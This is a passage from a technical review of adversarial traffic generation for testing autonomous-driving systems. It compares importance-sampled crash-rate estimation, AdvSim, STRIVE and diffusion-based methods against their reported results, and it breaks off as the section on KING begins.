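$$\hat{q}(s,a)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ and $\hat{q}$ estimates the reward that follows. If every action leads to the same expected reward, these terms cancel out on average, because the probabilities always sum to one. In any finite sample, though, they do not cancel exactly, and the remaining noise hides the few moments that matter. Dense reinforcement learning drops the uncritical moments and links the critical ones directly. On average the adjustment stays the same, and its variance falls.

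Feng and colleagues demonstrated this on a plain collision-seeking task, in which a network controlled the eight cars nearest the ego vehicle and received 20 points for a crash. Dropping uncritical moments removed 99.3% of the time steps from the training data. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

For crash-rate estimation, the reward is zero when no crash occurs. When one does, it is

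$$r = -\frac{P(x)}{q_\pi(x)} \cdot \frac{P(x)}{q_b(x)},$$

where $x$ is everything that happened in the test, $q_\pi$ is its probability under the network being trained, and $q_b$ is its probability under the policy that collects the training data. The network loses less when it makes the observed crashes more probable, which keeps the weights small and the estimate steady.

If the network collects its own data, it can also improve its score by no longer producing crashes with large weights. Feng and colleagues found that traffic trained this way underestimated the crash rate, so they collected all training data with a fixed policy that attacks with 1% probability at critical moments.

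On a two-lane highway, 0.32% of tests in the trained traffic ended in a crash, about 20,000 times the rate in natural traffic. Each crash was therefore weighted, on average, as about 0.00005 of a natural crash. The weighted rates of different crash types matched those in natural traffic within the stated precision. This comparison is fairly coarse because, at the reported rate, 234 million natural tests would contain only about 37 crashes.

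### A real car in simulated traffic

Feng and colleagues also tested a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove on two empty test tracks in Michigan (a 4-km highway loop and an urban course) and reacted to simulated cars. The table gives the number of tests needed to reach the 30% precision.

| Car and road | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
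|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: AV-I, highway, 400 m | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021: AV-II, highway, 400 m | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023: AV-I, two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023: AV-I, three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| 2023: simulated German roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| 2023: Lincoln, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
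| 2023: Lincoln, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The track results are the least informative about real roads, though they look the most impressive. The Lincoln would have needed roughly 10,000 loops with the traffic model learned from recordings, too many for an academic group, so Feng and colleagues used a simpler model built from randomised versions of standard driving formulas. The Lincoln also received the other cars' positions by radio, so the tests did not cover perception, and it planned its path with a conventional algorithm instead of a learned policy. The tests show that the method works with real hardware, but not how often this car would crash in Michigan.

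### The rare tail of the traffic model

Importance weighting estimates the crash rate in the simulated natural traffic, so any errors in how that traffic behaves carry over to the estimate. If simulated drivers make the dangerous cut-in once in a million tests but real drivers make it once in 100,000, its contribution to the estimate is ten times too low. Further tests make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error.

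The model is weakest for these rare manoeuvres. The 14,000 recorded lane changes are spread over all combinations of speeds and gaps, so they include few or no examples of the most dangerous ones. If no recorded driver made a manoeuvre in a given situation, the model gives it zero probability, and simulated cars never make it in that situation. They also never brake harder than 4 m/s², although tyres on dry asphalt allow more than twice that. Feng and colleagues checked their 2021 model by comparing speeds and gaps over about 20,000 km (12,000 miles) of simulated driving. This shows that ordinary driving looks right, but the distance is too short to test the crash rate, because a crash occurs only once in several hundred thousand miles.

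A poor stand-in driver can make the estimate look settled while it is still too low, although in theory it only slows the estimate down. If the stand-in avoids a kind of crash that the real car does not, the method never provokes that crash, so it appears only at its natural rate and counts in full. In the cut-in example, one such crash would outweigh 10,000 provoked ones, and the estimate stays too low until one occurs. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) makes the related criticism that importance sampling may not reach an accurate value when the number of tests is strictly limited.

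Most recent follow-up work tries to model the rare tail of driving behavior more accurately. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) notes that simulators often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates because data on risky driving are scarce. It fits the tail with a one- or two-parameter formula and reports simulated crash rates consistent with real statistics. CrashSim, from *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), retrieves information from real crashes that is relevant to the current scene and uses it to guide the simulated traffic.

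*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a driving test for automated cars that includes this weighting. It simulates traffic with a model calibrated to human driving, and reports that the model's natural traffic produces realistic crash rates and crash types. A later account of the test, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), acknowledges that dangerous events in a model learned from natural driving may not occur at their real rates. It therefore adds human errors to the simulation and adjusts their probabilities until the mix of crash types fits real crash data.

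This calibration ties the tail to actual crashes, which is not possible with recordings of ordinary driving. But it assumes that the crash rate from each error rises in proportion to how often the error occurs. That assumption fails for crashes that require two drivers to err at once, since doubling both error rates would quadruple the crash rate. The crash data also come from human drivers, and an automated car may be vulnerable to errors that people easily compensate for. Crash statistics are a poor guide to how often such errors occur, because these errors rarely end in a crash today.

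## AdvSim: black-box search over the paths of recorded vehicles

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Uber's self-driving unit, developed AdvSim in 2021 for driving systems that read raw lidar data. It takes six seconds of recorded driving, changes the path of a nearby vehicle within set physical limits, and keeps the version that leads the driving system to its worst plan. It does not estimate the probability of the crashes it finds.

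### One round of the search

Wang and colleagues started from 5,000 driving logs of 25 seconds each, recorded in several North American cities. In many stretches nobody comes close enough to endanger the ego vehicle, so they looked for the six seconds in each log in which the largest share of possible ego paths would end in a collision. They sampled 100 paths for every manoeuvre, such as keeping or changing lanes. This left 3,953 scenes for training and 409 for validation. Because these scenes were chosen for their difficulty, the collision rates below are higher than they would be in average driving.

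In every scene the driving system receives one second of lidar data and plans the next five. The search has six steps, and it repeats the last four:

1. Pick the vehicle that comes closest to the ego vehicle.
2. Sample 200,000 paths for it from the bicycle model. Discard any that leave the road, hit another road user or hit the path that the human driver took. If fewer than 100 remain, try the next-closest vehicle.
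3. Propose a starting state and a series of accelerations and changes of curvature, compute the resulting path, and replace it with the nearest path in the remaining set.
4. Edit the lidar scans to match.
5. Run the whole driving system, from detection to planning, and score its plan.
6. Add the path and its score to the history, which guides the next proposal.

In the main experiments the search stops after 75 proposals, and the highest-scoring path becomes the adversarial scenario.

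The adversary can brake or accelerate by at most 2 m/s², whereas the lead car of Kuutti and colleagues could brake at 6 m/s². The search has much more freedom over the adversary's starting state. It can shift the position by up to 5 m along each axis, the speed by up to 5 m/s and the heading by up to 45 degrees. Starting 5 m/s slower puts a vehicle 25 m farther back after five seconds, the same as braking at 2 m/s² the whole time. Much of the attack's strength may therefore come from changing the starting state rather than from dangerous driving.

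The second step makes every scenario solvable, because the ego vehicle can avoid a collision by following the path the human drove. This let Wang and colleagues reuse that path as the correct answer when they retrained a system. The guarantee is fairly weak, though, because the human never faced the altered vehicle, and the check covers only six seconds, so the path may end just short of a crash.

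### Editing the lidar scan

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. A car blocks the pulses that hit it, so the scan has no points in the area behind it. When AdvSim moves a car, it has to fill in the missing points behind the car's old position and remove the points behind its new one.

AdvSim relies on *LiDARsim*, a simulator that Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020) built from real recordings. They drove each street about three times, removed the moving objects and merged the scans into a 3D model of the empty street. They also assembled a library of more than 25,000 objects from labelled scans, mirroring each vehicle to fill in the side the sensor had missed.

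AdvSim deletes the vehicle's points at its old position and simulates the pulses that would now reach the empty street. It then inserts a vehicle from the library at the new position. After each change, it compares the real and simulated scans pulse by pulse and keeps the shorter distance, so anything behind the inserted vehicle disappears. A neural network predicts which pulses return too weakly to register, since real scans contain about 10% fewer points than geometry alone would give.

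The library was limited to rigid objects. Pedestrians and cyclists change shape as they move, and AdvSim leaves them on their recorded paths.

### Scoring the plan

The search maximises a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{IL}}(\tau_h, \tau_0) + \sum_t \ell^{\,t}_{\text{col}} + \sum_t c^{\,t}.$$

The first part is the distance between the ego vehicle's plan $\tau_0$ and the human's path $\tau_h$. The second sums a collision cost over the time steps $t$, and the third penalises lane violations, high acceleration and jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration).

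Wang and colleagues tried these parts separately and together on P3, one of their four test systems, which collided in 8.5% of the unaltered scenes. The collision cost alone raised this rate to 30.6%, the distance from the human's path alone to 14.8%, and the two together to 32.0%. Adding the third part lowered the rate slightly, to 29.5%, so the main experiments leave it out. An older objective, which minimises the distance between the ego vehicle and other road users, reached only 13.5%, perhaps because cars in neighbouring lanes are often close without being in danger.

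A greater distance from the human's path does not by itself show that the plan got worse, because a car that brakes sensibly for the adversary also departs from what the human did.

### Four driving systems under attack

The main test altered one vehicle per scene. The table gives the share of the 409 validation scenes in which each system's plan led to a collision.

| System | How it chooses a path | Unaltered, within 5 s | Attacked, within 5 s | Attacked, within 3 s |
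|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Predicts the path directly from lidar and map features | 20.4% | 25.2% | 8.9% |
| NMP | Predicts a cost for each place and time, and picks a cheap path | 14.5% | 42.2% | 14.2% |
| PLT | Detects and forecasts road users, then weighs several safety costs | 12.1% | 31.6% | 5.5% |
| P3 | Predicts which parts of the road will be occupied, and avoids them | 8.5% | 32.0% | 3.9% |

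The average rises from 13.9% to 32.8%, an increase of 136%. Wang and colleagues describe the increase as "over 200% more". That is true of collisions within three seconds, where the average rises from 2.6% to 8.1%, but not of the five-second figures they quote. They may have meant that the new rate is over 200% of the old one.

The imitation-learned system changed least under attack, but it was not very robust, since it already crashed in a fifth of the unaltered scenes. Comparing NMP and PLT is more useful because the attack reduced their detection scores by similar amounts, from 81.7 to 72.7 for NMP and from 83.5 to 75.2 for PLT, yet NMP's collision rate rose by 27.7 percentage points and PLT's by only 19.5. Wang and colleagues attribute PLT's smaller increase to its planner, which combines hand-designed safety costs with learned weights.

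Simulated lidar data could have caused the drop in detection. Results from LiDARsim make this less likely, because a detector trained only on real scans scored 77.9 on fully simulated scans and 75.2 on real ones, by the same strict standard. However, 13.5% of individual vehicles were detected in one kind of scan and missed in the other. Re-rendering each adversary at its original position would show how much this matters, but AdvSim reports no such control.

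P3's collision rate almost quadrupled, while its score for recognising occupied road fell only from 64.9 to 63.2. That score is an average over the whole scene, so it could stay high even if P3 missed one crucial vehicle, but it seems more likely that much of P3's trouble lay in forecasting and planning rather than perception.

All of these results date from 2021, and researchers have since replaced the systems tested. *Lao Siji* (2026) compares one open-source planner from each major family and includes none of AdvSim's four systems.

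### Five ways to search

AdvSim needs only the score of each plan, so any black-box method can direct the search. Wang and colleagues compared five on P3.

| Method | How it picks the next path | Queries | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a model to past scores | 75 | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | Mutates the best paths found so far | 1,600 | 23.3% |
| NES | Estimates a gradient from small random changes | 400 | 19.1% |
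| Random search | Takes a small random step, and reverses it if the score does not rise | 100 | 14.7% |
| Bandit-TD | Estimates a gradient, reusing earlier estimates | 100 | 14.6% |

Bayesian optimisation caused the most collisions with the fewest queries. After 20 initial queries, it fits a statistical model that gives every untried proposal $\delta$ a predicted score $\mu(\delta)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(\delta)$. It then tries the proposal with the highest value of

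$$\mu(\delta) + 3\,\sigma(\delta),$$

which favours proposals that look dangerous and those about which the model knows little. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for its success. Each path depends on only a few numbers, which suits this kind of model. The score also changes abruptly as the path changes, which makes gradients estimated from nearby trials unreliable.

The 28.5% collision rate conflicts with the 32.0% reported elsewhere in the paper for the same method on P3. The other measurements in the two rows are identical, so one of the collision rates is probably an error. Bayesian optimisation ranks first with either rate.

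Each query takes about three seconds of GPU time. At 75 queries per scene, the validation set takes roughly a day on one GPU, while the genetic algorithm would need more than three weeks. Queries are this fast partly because the design is open-loop. The ego vehicle's recorded motion stays the same throughout the search, so AdvSim can simulate the background once and reuse it.

### More adversaries, fewer crashes

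Altering a second vehicle raised P3's collision rate from 32.0% to 33.5%, a difference of about six scenes. Altering more vehicles lowered the rate to 30.6% with three, 28.4% with four and 26.9% with five.

Adding adversaries should not make the worst case safer, since a search that controls five vehicles could leave four of them close to their recorded paths. The decline is therefore probably due to a weaker search. Wang and colleagues suggest that a physically plausible combination is harder to find with more vehicles, because only a limited number of paths is sampled for each. Each extra vehicle also adds parameters to optimise.

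The scenes did become harder in other ways as the number of adversaries rose from one to five. P3's score for forecasting which parts of the road would be occupied five seconds ahead fell from 45.9 to 30.5, and the lateral acceleration of its plans rose from 3.18 to 4.62 m/s².

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found a similar pattern in closed-loop tests in CARLA, where several background vehicles assist one main adversary. Collision rates were 80.3% with two helpers, 82.0% with four and 78.1% with six. The paper attributes the drop to too many oddly behaving vehicles, which get in each other's way and make the ego vehicle cautious. Caution explains AdvSim's results less well, because P3 planned sharper manoeuvres as the number of adversaries grew.

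### Which crashes carry over to other systems

Wang and colleagues also ran each system on the scenarios they had generated against the others. The table's rows give the source of the scenarios, and its columns give the system that drove in them. The brackets give the change in percentage points from the unaltered scenes.

| Scenarios generated against | Imitation learning | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
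| None (unaltered scenes) | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Imitation learning | 25.2% (+4.8) | 17.1% (+2.6) | 9.5% (−2.6) | 6.8% (−1.7) |
| NMP | 24.9% (+4.5) | 42.2% (+27.7) | 14.5% (+2.4) | 14.0% (+5.5) |
| PLT | 21.2% (+0.8) | 21.5% (+7.0) | 31.6% (+19.5) | 13.1% (+4.6) |
| P3 | 26.4% (+6.0) | 24.2% (+9.7) | 22.2% (+10.1) | 32.0% (+23.5) |

Most of the added danger does not transfer to other systems. NMP's collision rate rises by 27.7 points in scenarios generated against it, but by only 2.6 to 9.7 points in those generated against the other systems. For PLT and P3, the scenarios generated against the imitation-learned system are easier than the unaltered scenes. This can happen because moving a vehicle to create a conflict for one system may remove a conflict for another.

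Scenarios generated against P3 transfer best to the other planners, adding 6.0 points for imitation learning, 9.7 for NMP and 10.1 for PLT. Wang and colleagues attribute this to P3 being the most robust of the four in unaltered traffic. This is reasonable, because a scenario that defeats a good planner is more likely to be inherently hard, but four planners are too few to establish it.

The imitation-learned system crashed more often in scenarios generated against P3 (26.4%) than in those generated against itself (25.2%). The direct search therefore missed some of the system's weaknesses, so AdvSim's collision rates are best read as lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve within the same limits. A developer who tests a new system on scenarios generated against an old one will probably underestimate the new system's weaknesses too, and should rerun the search against it.

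### Five seconds without a reaction

The main limitation of these results is that AdvSim's evaluation is open-loop. If the adversary drives normally for two seconds and then swerves, the ego vehicle still follows its original five-second plan.

The timing of the collisions suggests that this matters a great deal. Under attack, 88% of P3's collisions, 83% of PLT's and about two thirds of the other two systems' happened after the third second. By then, a planner that updates ten times a second, as in the closed-loop tests of *Lao Siji*, would have revised its plan about 30 times. Many of these crashes would probably not happen in a closed loop. The same limitation affects the results on the unaltered scenes, which a human had driven safely but where the systems crashed in 8.5% to 20.4% of cases.

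*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives direct evidence that open-loop attack scores can be misleading. Training the camera-based planner DiffusionDrive on one set of scenes produced its lowest collision rate in an open-loop adversarial test, but its closed-loop collision rate was 38.8%, slightly worse than the original planner's 37.5%.

Adversarial traffic can still degrade planners in closed-loop testing. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that the performance of two newer planners, UniAD and VAD, dropped notably once adversarial vehicles joined the traffic. In one example, UniAD began to evade the adversary but still hit it. Several of AdvSim's developers later used closed-loop simulation in *Adv3D* (Sarva, Wang and colleagues, 2023) to search for vehicle shapes that cause a full driving system to fail.

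Xu and colleagues also ran AdvSim's search itself in closed loop, rebuilding it in CARLA for SafeBench, where 62.0% of its scenarios caused a collision. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* reports a collision rate of 41.7% for AdvSim on the same eight scenario types. In both comparisons, a plain grid search over the parameters of hand-written scenarios caused collisions more often, at 67.0% in the first and 49.3% in the second.

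Both studies tested drivers trained by reinforcement learning, so neither figure measures how AdvSim's original four systems would have fared with the chance to react. The basic SafeBench drivers were also poorly equipped to avoid a crash because they could not detect a car approaching from the side. Their only inputs were the distance to the next route point, their speed, their rate of turn, and a signal for a vehicle ahead.

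## STRIVE: search inside a learned model of traffic

AdvSim keeps an adversary within physical limits, but a car can obey those limits and still move in ways no driver would. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem with STRIVE, which searches for crashes inside a neural network that has learned how traffic moves from recordings. STRIVE adjusts all the vehicles around the ego vehicle at once, and the search determines which one becomes the adversary.

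Each scenario starts from eight seconds of driving in nuScenes. The first two seconds stay as recorded, and the search alters the other six. The planner under attack receives the true positions of other vehicles instead of sensor data.

### The traffic model

The network is a conditional variational autoencoder, a model that compresses data into short lists of numbers and can turn new lists into new examples. It has three parts:

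- The encoder compresses each vehicle's recorded future into 32 numbers, called a latent vector.
- The prior network receives only the past motion and the map. For each vehicle it outputs a bell curve over latent vectors, which gives the likelihood of each possible future.
- The decoder turns latent vectors back into motion.

All three treat the scene as a graph in which every vehicle is linked to every other. In each half-second step, the vehicles' nodes exchange information, the decoder outputs a forward and a turning acceleration for each vehicle, and the bicycle model computes the next positions. A car can therefore slow down behind a braking car even if the search has not changed the following car's latent vector.

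Training reduces the difference between the decoded and recorded paths. It also brings the encoder's distribution and the prior closer together, so that latent vectors drawn from the prior alone decode into plausible traffic.

Searching over latent vectors helps because the decoder may turn a small change in a vector into a different learned manoeuvre, such as going first instead of yielding, and the surrounding cars adjust. A small change in acceleration would only bend the path. The search can also use the prior's bell curves to penalise unusual behaviour. It does not have fewer values to optimise, since each vehicle's latent vector has 32 numbers, while two accelerations at each of twelve half-second steps make 24.

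None of this guarantees lifelike motion, because the decoder learned from recorded traffic and may behave oddly for latent vectors far from those it was trained on. The bicycle model still keeps each path physically plausible in those cases. Even without an attack, 5.6% of vehicles in the traffic model's sampled futures overlapped another vehicle, and 10.6% of paths left the drivable area. Removing the bicycle model lowered these figures to 3.7% and 7.2%, but Rempe and colleagues kept it because individual vehicles moved less realistically without it.

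### A stand-in for the planner

STRIVE improves the traffic by following gradients, but it treats the planner as a black box and cannot compute gradients through it. It therefore gives the ego vehicle a latent vector of its own, $z_{\text{ego}}$, from which the decoder produces an estimated ego path $\hat{Y}$. At each of 200 steps, the real planner drives through the current traffic and produces its true path $Y$. The search then adjusts $z_{\text{ego}}$ to minimise

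$$\lVert \hat{Y} - Y \rVert^2 - \alpha \log p(z_{\text{ego}}),$$

where $p$ is the likelihood under the prior. With $\alpha = 0.00001$, matching the planner matters far more than driving typically.

The search steers the other vehicles toward this differentiable stand-in. For the rule-based planner in the experiments, the stand-in ended up 1.23 m and 3.8 degrees off the true path on average, a moderate error for a car 4.1 m long. The search took six to seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles.

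### How the search picks an adversary

While the stand-in follows the planner, the search adjusts the other vehicles' latent vectors to minimise a sum of four terms. The first draws those vehicles towards the ego vehicle, the second keeps their latent vectors likely under the prior, the third keeps their motion close to what was recorded, and the fourth penalises them for leaving the road or hitting each other.

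The attraction term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{i,t} \delta_{i,t}\, d_{i,t}^2, \qquad \delta_{i,t} = \frac{e^{-d_{i,t}}}{\sum_{j,s} e^{-d_{j,s}}},$$

where $d_{i,t}$ is the distance between vehicle $i$ and the stand-in at time $t$. The weights $\delta$ add up to one, and most of the weight goes to the vehicle and moment closest to contact. This makes the choice of adversary soft, since another vehicle can take over if it gets closer during the search.

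The prior term uses the same weights in reverse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i \log p(z_i), \qquad w_i = \gamma_i + 0.005\,(1-\gamma_i), \qquad \gamma_i = 1 - \sum_t \delta_{i,t}.$$

Suppose we consider a single moment, when one vehicle is 6 m from the stand-in and another is 9 m away. The nearer vehicle receives 95% of the attraction and has a prior weight of about 0.05, compared with 0.95 for the other. If the gap between their distances were 10 m instead of 3 m, the nearer vehicle's prior weight would fall almost to the minimum of 0.005, about 1/200 of a bystander's.

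STRIVE applies the prior mainly to the bystanders and only weakly to the likely collider. It does so because the traffic model's training data contain no collisions, and a strong prior made it hard for any vehicle to cause one. The collider must still obey the bicycle model and is penalised for leaving the road, but its penalty for departing from its recorded motion is also up to ten times weaker than a bystander's.

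The search applies no attraction to vehicles behind the planner, which discourages deliberate rear-end collisions. In several cases, though, it made a car ahead brake suddenly, so that the planner braked too and another vehicle hit it from behind. Rempe and colleagues therefore added a penalty for collisions between the planner and the vehicles behind it.

Rempe and colleagues tested the terms by removing them in turn. The last two columns give the negative log-likelihood under the traffic model, where lower numbers mean more typical driving. Each row covers only the crashes that its version of the method produced.

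| Version of the search | Collision rate | Solvable share | Adversary | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 27.4% | 86.8% | 555.9 | 365.2 |
| No prior term | 27.2% | 83.9% | 571.8 | 486.0 |
| No pull towards the recording | 34.6% | 80.1% | 611.6 | 6.8 |
| No such pull, equal prior weight for all | 30.5% | 76.1% | 110.4 | 3.0 |
| As above, with every vehicle attacking | 45.9% | 58.1% | 230.8 | 127.9 |

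Removing the prior term barely changed the adversary's score but made the bystanders clearly less typical, as the weights would suggest. Giving the adversary a smaller prior weight was also less necessary than the design implies. With no pull towards the recording, using the same prior weight for the adversary and bystanders lowered the collision rate only from 34.6% to 30.5% and improved the adversary's score from 611.6 to 110.4. A developer who wants crashes from ordinary driving could use this setting, although a smaller share of its crashes was solvable.

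The likelihood score is an imperfect measure of realism. Bystanders held near their recorded motion scored 365.2, while those free to drift from it scored 6.8 (lower means more likely). Real driving can score much worse than the model's typical output, so a poor score alone does not show that a manoeuvre is unrealistic.

### Looking for a way out

The search can also produce crashes that no driver could avoid, for instance by boxing in the ego vehicle. STRIVE therefore runs another optimisation after each successful attack. It keeps the other vehicles on their adversarial paths and adjusts the ego vehicle's latent vector to find a likely path that hits nothing and stays on the road. If it finds none, it discards the scenario.

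AdvSim guaranteed an escape path by forbidding any adversary from crossing the human driver's recorded path. STRIVE permits more kinds of attack by allowing such crossings and checking afterwards for an escape path. It also follows the escape path for eight seconds instead of six, so that the path does not end just before another crash.

The check can err in both directions. The optimisation uses the whole scenario, so it can evade an attack before any sign of it. In one example, the ego vehicle avoids the crash by not entering the roundabout. A scenario can therefore count as solvable even though a driver who saw only the present would have crashed.

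The optimisation can also fail to find a way to avoid the crash when one exists. Rempe and colleagues ran the rule-based planner with many different parameter settings. On average, 29.8% of the settings avoided the crash in scenarios with a known solution, compared with 11.8% in scenarios without one. The filter separates harder scenarios from easier ones, but it discards some crashes that the planner could have avoided.

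### Results without a learned policy

Rempe and colleagues started with 1,200 nuScenes sequences and kept fewer than 500. They kept a sequence only if another vehicle came within 10 m of the ego vehicle, and not from behind, in at least one of 20 futures sampled from the traffic model. The collision rates below apply to this selected set, and the solvable share is the fraction of collisions that were solvable.

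| Ego vehicle | Collisions, unaltered traffic | Collisions under attack | Solvable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner | 1.2% | 27.4% | 86.8% |
| Replayed human path | 0% | 43.7% | 82.4% |

The rule-based planner predicts that other vehicles will follow their lanes, proposes paths along its own lane, and picks the one that covers the most distance at a low estimated risk of collision. It replans five times a second and cannot change lanes. The other planner only repeats what the human driver did. Because neither planner was trained by imitation, these results give no direct evidence about learned driving policies, though they do show that the search finds crashes. Rempe and colleagues also used the scenarios to tune the rule-based planner.

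The number of vehicles in a scene had little effect on the collision rate, which was 21.2% in scenes with at least 20 vehicles. AdvSim's search had become weaker as it controlled more vehicles, whereas STRIVE concentrates its changes on the few vehicles close to the ego vehicle.

To measure what the traffic model contributes, Rempe and colleagues built a simpler attack that resembles AdvSim. It optimises the accelerations of one preselected vehicle through the bicycle model, without a learned prior. They compared the two methods on 139 scenarios in which both caused a crash.

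| Measure | Bicycle-model attack | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Adversary leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Negative log-likelihood of the adversary | 962.9 | 323.4 |
| Solvable share | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The halved acceleration is the clearest gain. The off-road difference is only about eight scenarios, and STRIVE's 10.8% is close to the traffic model's rate without an attack. The likelihood comparison favours STRIVE because its own traffic model computes the score, and the solution search runs in the same model.

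All these comparisons use the replayed path, so the ego vehicle never reacts. Against the rule-based planner, the simpler attack would have had to rerun the planner many times to estimate gradients, which took several hours per scenario.

STRIVE's learned prior also makes some realistic attacks harder to find. Parked cars rarely pull out in the training data, so the search has difficulty producing this manoeuvre, although a competent driver should be ready for it.

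### Guided diffusion

Most later work replaces the search for a single set of latent vectors with a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from recorded traffic. To generate a scenario, it starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step until a plausible motion remains. Guidance shifts the steps towards a desired behaviour. Ideally, the result is a sample from

$$p(x) \propto q(x)\, e^{-\beta E(x)},$$

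where $q$ is the learned distribution of traffic, $E$ is an energy that is low for the behaviour the developer wants, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. With $\beta = 0$ the model produces ordinary traffic. The adversary stays subject to $q$, although a very large $\beta$ would free it almost as completely as STRIVE's weights do.

*Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison with STRIVE, because it uses the same type of encoder and decoder but generates the latent vectors by diffusion. It tests three methods on nuScenes with a rule-based planner.

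| Method | Adversary hits ego vehicle | Adversary leaves the road | Adversary hits a bystander | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | 24.7% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 338 s |
| STRIVE | 22.7% | 18.9% | 0.9% | 610 s |
| Guided latent diffusion | 38.2% | 11.5% | 5.7% | 172 s |

Diffusion caused more crashes than STRIVE in less than a third of the time. Its adversary left the road less often but hit bystanders about six times as often. It also accelerated harder, at 1.14 compared with 0.88 for STRIVE. Peng and colleagues treat higher acceleration as a sign of a stronger attack, whereas Rempe and colleagues treat low acceleration as a sign of plausible driving.

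In this test STRIVE's adversaries left the road more often than AdvSim's. Rempe and colleagues found the reverse when they compared STRIVE with their own simpler attack, so the evidence that a learned prior keeps adversaries on the road is weak. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) attributes overly aggressive and map-violating paths to objectives such as STRIVE's, which minimise distance without accounting for scene context.

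*RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the many cleaning steps with a single one. In its tests on 100 nuScenes scenes, STRIVE had the highest collision score at every number of controlled vehicles from two to ten, but its realism score fell from 0.62 to 0.14 as the number rose, while RiskFlow's fell from 0.92 to 0.58.

The collision score in this comparison is a poor measure of attacks on a driving policy because it counts crashes between any two vehicles. With five controlled vehicles, RiskFlow's model produced a collision in 49% of scenes without guidance and 46% with full guidance. Most of these crashes may therefore come from imperfect traffic simulation, and STRIVE's high score may partly reflect the same problem.

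### Adversaries that replan

STRIVE's rule-based planner reacts to the traffic, but the adversary's path is fixed once the search ends, so it may no longer cause a collision if the planner is modified. A diffusion model can instead generate a new path for the adversary about every second, based on the current state of the scene.

*CrashDiffuser* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) also controls where the vehicles touch. A vision-language model chooses the adversary's speed change, turn and stage of the attack. The diffusion model then proposes 20 two-second paths, and the adversary drives the first second of the best one before replanning. In 208 scenes from the Waymo data, the adversary hit its target in 50.3% of single attempts and in 68.0% of scenes within three attempts. It hit the requested part of the target (head, side or rear) in 40.1% of cases. A requested rear impact is the kind of crash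 STRIVE tries to suppress, so the two methods' collision rates measure different things.

In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested planners trained on recorded human driving, which STRIVE's experiments had not done. They trained a diffusion model on nuPlan, a dataset of 1,500 hours of driving, and used it both to plan for the ego vehicle and to control an adversary. Guidance steers only the adversary, while the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model.

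Their energies describe manoeuvres more than crashes. The cut-in energy is the adversary's average squared distance from the centreline of the ego vehicle's lane, and the braking energy penalises progress beyond a gradually slowing profile. Neither rewards contact, so a collision depends on how the planner responds. For intersections, however, they use an energy based on time to collision. They found that aiming the adversary at the ego vehicle's current position could cause abrupt, unavoidable crashes, so they aimed it at a later point on the ego vehicle's path.

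The main test combined cut-ins with braking in 25 scenes. It compared Diffusion Planner, an existing design, with a variant that processes the surrounding scene and the planned paths together from an earlier stage. The nuPlan score combines safety, progress and comfort, and a higher score is better.

| Planner | At-fault collisions, no adversary | At-fault collisions, attacked | nuPlan score, no adversary | nuPlan score, attacked |
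|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 4% | 23% | 80.5 | 67.3 |
| New variant | 4% | 26% | 84.7 | 54.0 |

Both planners had far more collisions that nuPlan's rules count as the ego vehicle's fault. This is better evidence about imitation-learned policies than STRIVE's results, though the sample is small. The variant scored higher in ordinary traffic and lost more under attack, but the three-percentage-point difference in collisions is less than one scene out of 25. Pal and colleagues chose the scenes by hand, using criteria set before they evaluated either planner, and acknowledge that this may have introduced unintended bias.

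The STRIVE paper also reports that the adversary's speed, jerk and accelerations stayed fairly close to those of ordinary driving. This is evidence that each movement is realistic, but not that the whole sequence is, since cutting in and then braking may be very rare even when both are smooth.

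## KING: gradients through a simple model of vehicle motion

STRIVE fits a differentiable stand-in to the planner because it cannot compute gradients through the planner. In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) asked whether a gradient search needs the planner's gradients at all. At every step, a simulator renders what the ego vehicle observes, runs the driving policy and moves the vehicles. CARLA provides no derivatives for its camera and lidar rendering, but the bicycle model provides them for the vehicles' motion. Hanselmann and colleagues found that the motion derivatives alone are enough to turn most of the harmless scenarios into crashes.

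### 640 numbers and three costs

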